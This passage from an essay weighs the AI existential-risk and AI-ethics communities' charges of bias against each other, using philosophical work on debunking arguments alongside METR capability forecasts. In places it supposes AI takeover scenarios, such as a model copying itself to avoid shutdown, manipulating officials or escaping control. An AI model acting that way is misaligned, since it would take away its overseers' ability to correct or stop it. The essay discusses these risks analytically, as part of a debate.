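Belief in a single scale of intelligence makes the takeover scenario easier to imagine, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking takeover first. A pluralist could fear that a machine will become better than people at designing viruses, breaking into computers and manipulating officials, without believing that these abilities form a single intelligence. Bostrom's two theses require a system that is very good at pursuing its goals, and a collection of separate skills might be enough for that. A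 realist could expect superintelligence and think it will be easy to control.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-style text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents concern about existential risk, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of present harms, and the investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists.

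The contrast between MIRI and DAIR looks much more like a conflict of values than anything in the podcast study. MIRI puts human survival first and wants governments to create an "off switch" for AI development. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities and lets them help shape it. However, part of the difference must come from the kind of text, since manifestos are written to announce values, while a podcast host asks guests to explain how things work. The comparison also uses only one document from each camp, which is very little evidence about a community.

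MIRI and DAIR are both willing to refuse technology that companies can build. Andreessen rejects this attitude completely. The two communities are closer to each other than either is to him on whether AI development should simply go ahead.

### The pace of capabilities

One disputed forecast, how quickly AI will improve, is now easier to assess. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours has a time horizon of two hours.

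*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a blog post about METR's 2026 update, reports that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicts that progress will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

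Such fast progress is hard to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it had to find longer ones as models improved. Most are also software tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check, because models are easiest to train where a computer can verify the answer.

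These results seriously weaken the case of anyone who dismissed advanced AI because they expected slow progress. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, the predecessor of the 2023 debate, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to gains on AI tests that were later achieved. The 2023 sceptics' median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans now looks very hard to defend.

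Rapid progress is weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the 2023 debate, the disagreement did not seem to depend much on progress in many AI capabilities, and both groups already expected very capable AI this century. LeCun could accept METR's figures and still maintain that each new model is a small enough step for engineers to add safeguards, though they have less time if capabilities grow tenfold a year. Yampolskiy's claim that permanent control is impossible doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. A pluralist can accept the figures as a measure of software engineering and deny that they measure intelligence, but that distinction becomes less reassuring as the list of tasks grows.

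A time horizon measures how much work a model can finish. It doesn't show whether the model could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which both groups agreed in 2023 would matter, or what goals it would pursue without supervision.

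## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Disputes about how advanced AI will behave are hard to settle, so it is tempting to explain why people hold a view instead of testing it. A standpoint explanation attributes someone's priorities to their social position, interests or culture, and not to their reasons. Philosophers have long debated whether such explanations can discredit a belief, mostly in discussions of religion and morality. An explanation of this kind can sometimes discredit a belief, if it shows that the person would probably have held it whether or not it was true, but even then it is not evidence for the opposite belief.

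### The genetic fallacy

The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that Greeks pictured their gods as human, and that horses, if they could paint, would give the gods the bodies of horses. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, observes that we instinctively feel the force of this remark. It makes Greek religion look like vanity, but gods who look human could still exist. To conclude from the Greeks' vanity that their gods cannot look human is to commit the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true.

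Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Four years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", how someone arrived at a theory, from the "context of justification", whether there are good grounds for it. He seems to have been responding to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his. He drew the distinction in a book he wrote in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. If a theory's origin is irrelevant to whether it is justified, its author's ancestry is no reason to dismiss it.

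Tracing a belief to an illness doesn't refute it either. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that can reportedly cause self-loathing. Even if this is right, a critic of Marx still has to find flaws in the reasons he gave.

Some origins do count against a belief, though. Suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that her neighbour is a thief. Her belief is unjustified because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the neighbour stole anything, and she should give it up once she realises how she formed it. Having a cause is not itself the problem, since every belief has one. Kahane calls a process like the coin toss "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.

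### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not track the truth. Kahane sets it out in three steps:

1. **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that process is off track.
3. **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

One of his examples is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. If he leaves his job, she thinks him wise, but she would have thought him wise for staying too. Philosophers have made arguments with this structure about many subjects, including colour, mathematics, religion and time (Korman, 2019, *Debunking arguments*).

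The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because off-track factors appear in the history of every belief. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. That doesn't discredit his belief, since he also had scientific grounds for it. A debunking argument works only if the off-track process produced the belief without help from anything that tracks the truth.

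A belief that begins badly can also gain good support later. Marx's illness might have given him the idea of alienation, and he might then have looked for reasons to believe it and found some. A debunker would have to show that he found none, or that the illness also determined which reasons convinced him. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities often skip this step. They propose a surprising cause for a view, start treating the proposal as established, and then declare the view discredited.

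Even a successful debunking argument shows only that the mother is not justified in thinking her son wise. He may still be wise, and a colleague who knows why he left could be justified in thinking so. The mother's bias does not make him any more likely to be a fool. His former wife may be just as certain that everything he does is stupid, and a debunker can dismiss both women's opinions without learning whether he is wise.

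### What a biased alarm is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how much should change when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose a country has 1,000 old dams, 100 of which are dangerous. Someone who knows only this should put the chance that a particular dam is dangerous at 10%. Then a campaign group sounds the alarm about it. How much the alarm should change the estimate depends on how often the group warns about dangerous dams and how often it warns about safe ones:

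| How the group behaves | Alarms about the 100 dangerous dams | Alarms about the 900 safe dams | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to warn about either | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| 1.5 times likelier to warn about a dangerous dam | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| 1.5 times likelier to warn about a safe dam | 40 | 540 | 7% |

If the group chooses dams to attract donations, without regard to their condition, it might warn about 60% of both dangerous and safe dams. Of its 600 alarms, 60 would concern dangerous dams, the same 10% as before. If it warns about 60% of dangerous dams but only 40% of safe ones, 60 of its 420 alarms are correct, or about 14%.

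Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer for any number of dams. The initial odds of danger are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 1.5, the ratio between the two warning rates, gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or a probability of 1 in 7.

Suppose a local resident trusted the group and raised her estimate to 14%, then learned that its alarms had nothing to do with the condition of the dams. She should go back to 10%, because full debunking only removes the group's testimony as evidence. She shouldn't conclude that the dam is safer than average unless the group warns about safe dams more often than unsafe ones, as in the last row, and a wish for donations isn't evidence that it does.

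Proof that a source is completely uninformative is rare. If the resident thinks the group is equally likely to behave as in the first row or the second, her estimate should be about 12%. If her original 10% also came from the group, she has to find another starting point.

The group's evidence still counts even if its alarm has been debunked. Suppose the group publishes a photograph of a crack, and engineers know that such cracks are four times as common in dangerous dams as in safe ones. The chance of danger rises to about 31%, whatever the photographer's motives. Motives do matter if the group photographed every part of the wall and published only the worst picture, because readers then need to know what it left out.

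### The accident of upbringing

People are much more likely to realise that they would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere than to learn that their beliefs came from something as uninformative as a coin toss. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in the communist movement in Montreal, was disturbed to know that a childhood in a richer part of the city might have given him less radical views.

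In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither has an argument the other hasn't heard. But each realises that if they had changed places, she would now hold her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions. It should trouble people without a twin just as much, because they can easily imagine one.

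Philosophical beliefs are at risk, as well as religious and political ones. In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford generally accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which are true by the meanings of their words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on more than meaning. W. V. Quine and most of the students at Harvard rejected this distinction. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad, but he could not believe that students at each university had come to agree with their teachers by coincidence.

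Cohen turned the worry into an argument with three premises. It is irrational to hold a belief over a rival one if you know you have no good reason to prefer it. You have no good reason to prefer it unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival belief. Many people can see that their grounds are no better, and that only their upbringing explains the difference in belief. It follows that their beliefs are irrational. Cohen found it hard to fault the premises or accept the conclusion, and he never decided which was wrong.

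The argument doesn't undermine every belief that comes from upbringing. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round might have believed it was flat if she had grown up among flat-earthers, but she can still show that her reasons are better than theirs.

Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, rejects the premise that people can see their reasons are no better than their rivals'. Boot argues that people who have thought about their beliefs usually consider their reasons better, or they would change their minds, as David Hume did when he gave up his childhood Presbyterianism. They may have first acquired their beliefs from their upbringing, but they now hold them because they have reflected on them. Boot also asks why Quine and his Oxford opponent Peter Strawson should count as rational if their students, who weighed the same arguments, do not.

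The point about students is good, but reflection is not a complete answer. Oxford may have taught Cohen what to find convincing as well as what to believe. If so, his careful study of Quine was never likely to change his mind. Boot accepts that upbringing affects how people reflect, so he thinks it irrational to hold such beliefs without any doubt.

### When to lower confidence

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, offers a test for telling harmful influences on belief from harmless ones. She defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences are everywhere, so they can't all be reasons for doubt.

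In her main example, a woman in an experiment watches a short video, reads some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and finds the data so compelling that she buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to say that they hid subliminal cues in the video for half the participants, to make them find the data convincing, and that they cannot tell her which half she was in.

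The woman might reply that pet therapy does work, so she must have been in the lucky half. This is a bad answer because it relies on the judgement now in doubt. The experimenter might also have watched a doctored video at some time, but needn't worry about a mere possibility of error. The woman has evidence that error is probable in her case, since there was a 50% chance that she saw the cues.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it. How much they should revise depends on how likely the influence on their belief is to have misled them, and by how much.

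Under this rule, whether Cohen should have become less confident depends on the circumstances. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. They produced opposite beliefs, so if there is a fact of the matter, one of them must have been leading students astray. He had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have become less confident. But if Quine had been a spellbinding teacher and his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, a dull one, Cohen could have suspected that Harvard's students were just following Quine. He could then have kept his belief, because that suspicion wouldn't depend on any opinion about analytic truths.

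So learning that you would have believed otherwise in another setting matters if, as far as you can independently tell, that setting was about as good for finding the truth. This is why the twins should worry and the believer in a round earth need not. Joshua White reaches a compatible conclusion in *The epistemology of enculturation*, that culture's influence on a belief is not enough to make the belief irrational, even when the believer is aware of that influence.

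The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was less worried about where beliefs come from. He held that someone who has good reasons for a belief can simply count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that this would also allow people to ignore the news that a hypnotist had planted a belief in them, or that their biology textbook was badly out of date. Her reply seems right, because information about how well someone has judged the evidence is also evidence they should consider.

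### Upbringing and disagreement

Perhaps, as Roger White thinks, Cohen was troubled simply because clever people at Harvard disagreed with him. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case in which he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief but is also a good reason for it, so saying "you believe that because" is not in itself a criticism. According to Vavova, White argues that when learning where a belief came from does cast doubt on it, the doubt comes from something else, such as disagreement.

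Disagreement about a belief and evidence that the belief has a suspect origin often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose two equally careful pharmacists count the same tablets and get 212 and 214. At least one of them has miscounted, but the mistake has nothing to do with anyone's upbringing. Now suppose, in a case close to one of Vavova's, that a dictator has brainwashed a whole country into believing that it won a war. Everybody agrees, but a citizen who discovers the brainwashing still has a strong reason to doubt the belief.

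The two discoveries also support different conclusions. A pharmacist who counted 212 has lost some confidence in that number and gained some evidence for 214, because her colleague is usually right. The citizen has lost his reason for thinking that his country won, but the brainwashing alone doesn't show that it lost. The pharmacists can count again. The citizen would learn nothing by asking other neighbours, so he needs evidence that the dictator could not have influenced, such as a foreign newspaper.

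### Srinivasan's doubts about debunking

Srinivasan is more pessimistic than Vavova about using a belief's origin to argue against it. She thinks the best hope for such an argument is the safety principle, under which a belief isn't knowledge if the method behind it could easily have produced a false one. Wishful thinking is unsafe in this sense even when the belief it produces is true.

She tests the principle on her own feminism. A critic points out that with a different education she would have had different politics, so her method of believing what her teachers believed is unsafe. She answers that her method was to reflect on her own and other women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, and that people who learn patriarchal beliefs use a different and worse method. The critic objects that she is assuming feminism is true. But he can treat both educations as a single unreliable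 method only by assuming that hers did not lead to knowledge.

Srinivasan notes that philosophers are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If the accident of where and when someone studied is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits this principle too, and the debunker can no longer use it.

However, Srinivasan doesn't think people can ignore where their beliefs came from. Anyone who keeps a belief after learning its history has to suppose that they were lucky in their origins. It is easy to suppose we were luckier than William Paley, who argued that nature showed intelligent design but died before Darwin was born, and who might well have changed his mind if he had read Darwin. It is less comfortable to claim such luck over a sincere opponent who already knows all the arguments. Srinivasan adds that it matters who makes the claim. She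 finds it less troubling when black women hold that their subjugation lets them see things about society that others miss, an idea from standpoint theory, than when powerful countries claim superior values to justify a war.

Her objection to debunking is strongest when two sides disagree about nearly everything that could be independent evidence. Vavova's rule works well for the woman with the puppy, because the experimenters' email has nothing to do with whether pets help the elderly. The rule is much harder to apply to a whole political outlook, because a feminist and her critic may also disagree about which education is likely to mislead people.

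Srinivasan points out that an idea's history can also show whom it serves. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that the language of human rights became prominent in the 1970s partly because it helped to legitimise Western intervention, while leaving room for inequality to grow enormously. If he is right, people may have reason to use that language differently or to add other demands to it. But it wouldn't follow that torture victims have no rights, because a belief can be true even if it serves the powerful.

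### Mannheim, Bloor and the same test for everyone

Early in the twentieth century, politicians liked to dismiss their opponents as ideologues while exempting themselves. Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity* (2019) describes how Karl Mannheim, whom many regard as the founder of the sociology of knowledge, tried to stop this by treating every intellectual position as one-sided and bound to a social location. His book *Ideology and Utopia* set off a major dispute in Germany, with more than 30 substantial papers published before Hitler came to power. Marxists had explained bourgeois thought by its social position. *A new concept of ideology* (1930), a critique of Mannheim, recounts that he explained Marxism the same way, so Marxists could not claim unrestricted validity for their own theory either.

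Mannheim's "relationism" requires readers to relate an assertion to a way of interpreting the world, and to relate that in turn to the social structure behind it. He denied that this makes all opinions equally good. In *Mannheim's Free-Floating Intelligentsia*, Mendel quotes him insisting that it does not abolish "criteria of rightness and wrongness". Critics replied that it ends in relativism anyway.

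The sociologist David Bloor extended the idea to natural science in 1976 with what he called the Strong Programme. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* sets out its four rules. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain true and false beliefs alike, use the same types of cause for both (the symmetry principle), and apply their explanations to sociology itself.

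Symmetry is meant to stop historians from lazily assuming that people accepted true theories because of the evidence and false ones because of prejudice. Early supporters of Copernicus, for example, had no good answer to the objection that loose objects should fly off a moving earth. Boot mentions that it took decades, and Newton's work, to provide one. So the theory's truth alone can't explain why they accepted it. A historian has to ask what they hoped to achieve with it, what training they had and whom they trusted, and ask the same about their opponents.

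### Does symmetry lead to scepticism?

Having social causes doesn't by itself discredit a belief. If it did, and every belief had social causes, nobody would be justified in believing anything, including the sociology of knowledge. A working clock and a stopped clock both have mechanical explanations, but only the working clock's reading depends on the actual time. Similarly, two people may both believe something because they trust their teachers, but if only one had teachers who checked what they taught, an observer can still prefer that person's belief.

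This reply depends on what counts as "the same types of cause". Bloor allowed for causes other than social ones, and if these include what an astronomer sees through a telescope, the symmetry principle is sensible and fairly mild. The principle becomes much more radical and much less believable if a sociologist explains beliefs only by social pressure, because that rules out in advance that observation sometimes changes people's minds.

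Bloor did call himself a relativist. In an interview with Briatte (2007), he said that the essential feature of every type of relativism was the rejection of absolutism. This is a much weaker position than general scepticism, because someone can deny that any theory is absolutely certain and still think some theories have far better evidence than others.

Bloor's rule that sociologists must explain their own beliefs too creates another problem for the sceptic. Anyone who says that social causes discredit all beliefs also discredits that statement. According to Srinivasan, this means the sceptic can give nobody a reason to agree, but it doesn't prove the sceptic wrong. Cultural theory faced a version of this problem too.

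Vavova's more practical answer is that people must rely on beliefs that are not in question to find out whether an influence has misled them. They can do this when the doubt concerns pet therapy or analytic truths, but if they set aside everything they believe, they have nothing left to judge their reliability by. Her rule therefore applies to doubts about particular beliefs, not to doubts about all their beliefs at once.

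Kahane thinks that anyone who cites an off-track influence on an opponent's belief should, in fairness, at least rule out the same or a similar influence on their own. Otherwise the argument may discredit both sides and leave the dispute where it was.

### Estimates of fact and moral weights

Debunkers need to know whether the process that produced a belief tracks the truth, and this is much easier to find out for some beliefs than for others. We can test a weather forecaster's reliability by comparing her forecasts with the weather. We can't do this for an event that has never happened, but the forecaster's record on other questions still offers some evidence, and people at least agree that the event either will or will not happen.

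Moral beliefs offer no comparable check, and philosophers dispute whether there is anything for them to track. Objectivists think that moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Anti-objectivists think that values come from people's deepest concerns, in which case there is no independent truth that those concerns could fail to match. Kahane argues that debunkers in ethics have overlooked this difference, and that their arguments work only against objectivists. Suppose a critic tells a father that he puts his own children first only because evolution favoured parents who did. If the father is an anti-objectivist, he can agree and keep putting them first.

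A debunking argument aimed at objectivists may discredit more beliefs than the debunker intends. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene used evolution to attack the common intuition that it is wrong to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five, but permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one instead of five. They attribute the difference to an inherited horror of close-range violence. But evolution also helps explain why people care about others at all, and why they think pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the horror of pushing someone, it seems to discredit the wish to save the five as well.

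Singer replies that equal concern for everyone comes from reason, since evolution would have favoured concern for relatives and useful partners. Kahane answers with the example of a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his garden. A friend tells him that his garden is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. That would be more consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, so is counting more of it. In the same way, extending an evolved concern for relatives to all of humanity doesn't give that concern a better origin.

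Objectivists can also challenge the causal premise. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if there are good moral reasons, and people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they recognise them, a purely scientific history of those beliefs is incomplete. Similarly, a history of why mathematicians accept a theorem would be incomplete without the proof. So evolution need not fully explain moral beliefs. A debunker will reply that nobody has shown that people recognise moral reasons, whereas mathematicians can check a proof.

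In one respect, the origin of a belief matters most for values. Moral arguments often end in an intuition that has no further argument behind it, so discrediting the intuition may leave the belief with no support. But values are also where it is hardest to show that a belief came from an unreliable process. Someone who denies that there are objective moral truths can still fault a moral view for being inconsistent, for depending on a factual mistake, or for being one that its holder would abandon after thinking about it more carefully. Learning where the view came from can prompt that thinking.

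Tom, the grant-maker in the earlier example, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and counted four future people for each person killed. If he got the probability from friends who would have given the same figure whatever the evidence, he should stop relying on them and look for a better estimate. But no forecasting record could show that they had misled him about how many future people to count, if he got that number from them too. A critic would have to convince him that there is a correct number, or give him a moral reason to choose a different one.

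## The charges of bias each community makes, tested

Members of each community explain the other's priorities by its politics, its money or its place in society. To judge whether such a charge discredits a priority, we need to ask whether evidence supports the claimed cause, whether that cause would have the same effect regardless of how dangerous AI is, and whether other reasons for the priority remain. By these tests, some charges are good reasons to stop relying on the word of particular people, such as AI executives who warn about their own products, but none shows that extinction is unlikely or that discrimination is unimportant.

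Some critics have defended their charges much more carefully than others. Critics of the AI safety community have argued in long papers that it has a dangerous ideology and unrepresentative values, so opponents can check and answer their arguments. The claim that talk of extinction serves AI companies comes mostly from editorials, interviews and social media. The charges against the AI ethics community are almost all made informally, in essays, newsletters and podcasts.

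### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology, extropians and cosmists hope to spread new kinds of mind through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three are rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism, and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future).

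In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces the paper. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism are still widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Bristow and colleagues report the blunter charge that elites worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to affect them.

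Even opponents accept some of this history. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as the beliefs that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Häggström concedes that talk of slowing AI down used to be almost taboo in AI safety, and that the heads of leading laboratories sign warnings about AI while racing to develop it.

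But this shared background doesn't explain well why anyone fears AI. Brennan points out that Gebru and Torres apply the label to both Andreessen, who thinks delay would cost lives, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. If the same ideas fit both views, they can't explain why AI safety researchers put catastrophe first. Globaia notes in its summary that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that not everyone associated with them holds every view. The paper could be entirely correct about why people want to build AGI without explaining why other people think it dangerous.

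Häggström reports Torres's reply that the disagreement between AI safety researchers and accelerationists is only temporary, because the safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence once they believe they have solved alignment. This may be true of some of them, but it is a prediction about what they would do with a machine they considered safe, and has no bearing on whether an unsafe one would kill people.

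People who dreamed of superintelligence would probably have discussed its dangers whether or not anyone could build it, so their agreement with one another shouldn't count for much as evidence. But Bostrom's arguments about goals still need an answer, because a reader can assess them without sharing his hopes for the future.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This is a good reason to oppose building AGI and also a reason to fear it, so AI safety researchers could adopt the argument without changing their priorities.

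The charge is more convincing as an explanation of what AI safety research leaves out. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. But part of this result comes from their method. They gave each paper a single label, and of their definitions of ethics and safety research, only the ethics one included discrimination. A paper mainly about racist chatbots would have counted as ethics, however dangerous its author thought the chatbots were.

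Their evidence from company policy is harder to dismiss. AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to act when a model becomes capable enough to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to escape control. Most of these frameworks have no equivalent threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. This shows that a narrow definition of safety has practical consequences, but not that eugenics is the reason for the narrow definition.

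Some of the evidence against AI safety researchers also needs checking. Gebru and Torres quote Hinton as saying that smarter machines are a more serious threat than bias. Häggström complains that they cut the last 14 words of the statement, in which Hinton said that bias needed urgent action. Silva and Oduro quote the same shortened version. Without the missing words, Hinton seems to dismiss a problem he was asking people to confront.

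Brennan goes too far in the other direction by claiming that the real disagreement is factual and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Maya and Tom agreed on every fact and still funded different work, because Tom counted future people. The TESCREAL critique is a good reason to ask whose interests AI safety researchers have in mind when they speak for all of humanity, but it doesn't lower the probability of a catastrophe.

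### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp make a narrower charge in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risk, and they call research on global catastrophe vital. They criticise the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe) and strong longtermism. They think this approach has shaped the field's best-known work, including Bostrom's.

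These values can greatly affect a ranking. By one of the lower estimates Cremer and Kemp cite, ten million billion people could live in the future even if humanity never left Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who reasons this way will put extinction first at almost any probability, so their ranking is very weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

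The values also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never developed much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put this future in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and in another survey fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of their work. But Cremer and Kemp don't treat any of this as a refutation, and they say plainly that representativeness doesn't show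 whether the approach's principles are right.

The critics object to the power that a small group could gain over everyone else's future. They reject the defence that existential risk researchers are only scholars exploring ideas, because these researchers have advised the British government and influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General. They define an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members a random draw would be unlikely to select. By that definition, AI ethics professors who advise governments are an elite too, and surveys do not show that the public wants them to put bias first.

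Cremer and Kemp also suspect that the approach distorts practical advice. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord rated AI the greatest existential risk of the next century, but recommended research on aligned AGI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suggest that techno-utopians are reluctant to give up a technology central to the future they want. That suspicion was reasonable in 2021, but it has fit the community less well since the 2023 letter called for a pause.

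The best reply is that people don't need longtermism to fear extinction. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument, but prefers to tell people that AI could kill them and their families within years. Cremer and Kemp largely agree that extinction would be bad on many moral views, and recommend studying its causes separately from the ethics of the far future. Their critique is a strong objection to any policy that rests on vast numbers of hypothetical lives, but it doesn't weaken the case for protecting people alive today.

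### Do warnings of extinction serve AI companies?

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference". Swoboda and colleagues discuss other critics who explain in more detail how companies benefit. A *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday talk weakens calls for regulation, and the philosopher David Thorstad argued that such talk lets companies present themselves as concerned about safety.

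Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives usually play down the dangers of their products, as they did in the tobacco and energy industries. They also think frightening the public would be risky for a company, because people would demand regulation. The comparison with tobacco has an obvious weakness, though, because a company that calls its AI powerful enough to threaten humanity also tells investors that it is extremely valuable, while a cigarette company gains nothing by calling its product deadly.

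Company interest can plausibly explain why some executives talk about extinction, but it explains where the idea came from much less well. Good's warning and Bostrom's book both appeared long before the companies were selling chatbots. Commercial interest can also favour the opposite message. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, saying that AI's current problems deserved our full attention, which is close to what many AI ethics researchers say. Clegg's job is not a reason to think those problems are unimportant.

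Executives have an incentive to make AI sound powerful whether or not it is dangerous, so their warnings are weak evidence on their own. Actions that require a sacrifice from their companies should be better evidence. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

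The delay does little to distinguish sincerity from marketing. Critics can call it cheap publicity, and the estimate supports their case, but a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe and expected its rivals to carry on might also choose a short delay, because a longer one would give those rivals the lead. A long pause that lost the company customers would be stronger evidence of sincerity, and lobbying against rules that bound every company equally would be strong evidence against it.

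Another event in November 2026 is better evidence about the AI safety community as a whole. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports on a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement Bryson had described as regulatory interference, organised the new statement and criticised Anthropic for dropping commitments to pause unilaterally. An organisation that existed to promote AI companies would be unlikely to attack one of them just before it sold shares to the public.

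The critics' best answer is that industrialists can influence research without anyone coordinating it. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology appear to limit what can be published in mainstream computer science. If they are right, some researchers are less independent than they look. But that pressure should discourage calls to stop AI development as well as criticism of companies' present conduct. The charge justifies discounting what executives say about extinction, but not arguments and experiments that outsiders can check.

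### Identity and the dismissal of extinction

Critics who accuse the AI ethics community of bias mostly question why its members dismiss extinction risk, and rarely why they care about discrimination. Häggström suggests their politics may be one reason for the dismissal. Many of them are close to the social justice movement, which sees problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups. A danger that would kill everyone doesn't fit this pattern, so they may accept even weak evidence that it isn't real.

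Häggström rightly calls this the most speculative part of his essay, since he offers no survey or experiment to support it. He looks for a psychological explanation because he thinks AI ethicists rarely give good arguments against existential risk, and his main example is his own debate with one of them, Virginia Dignum. But someone who thought the arguments for existential risk were weak would see nothing to explain. His diagnosis depends on his side being right about the danger, so it can't be an independent reason to think the other side is wrong.

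Some of the vocabulary in this debate has the same fault. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) separates "intellectual" scepticism, aimed at finding the truth, from "politicised" scepticism, driven by other motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), distinguish respectful "skeptics" from "denialists". Both distinctions could be useful if readers could identify people's motives, but if they can't, a writer can call the opponents they dislike denialists.

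Each side can easily make this kind of accusation against the other. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, six guests said that people are complacent about AI because its risks are unsettling, which leads to motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial. Another guest attributed fear of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Both explanations are possible, but the guests gave no evidence about the people they accused.

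The charge about identity would be serious if true, because loyalty to a political movement would lead people to dismiss extinction risk whether or not AI could kill everyone. But it would discredit only that dismissal. The case for acting on discrimination rests on documented cases, such as the hospital software, cited by Silva and Oduro, that referred too few Black patients for extra care. That evidence would be just as good even if every researcher who collected it had political motives.

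### The reasons critics give

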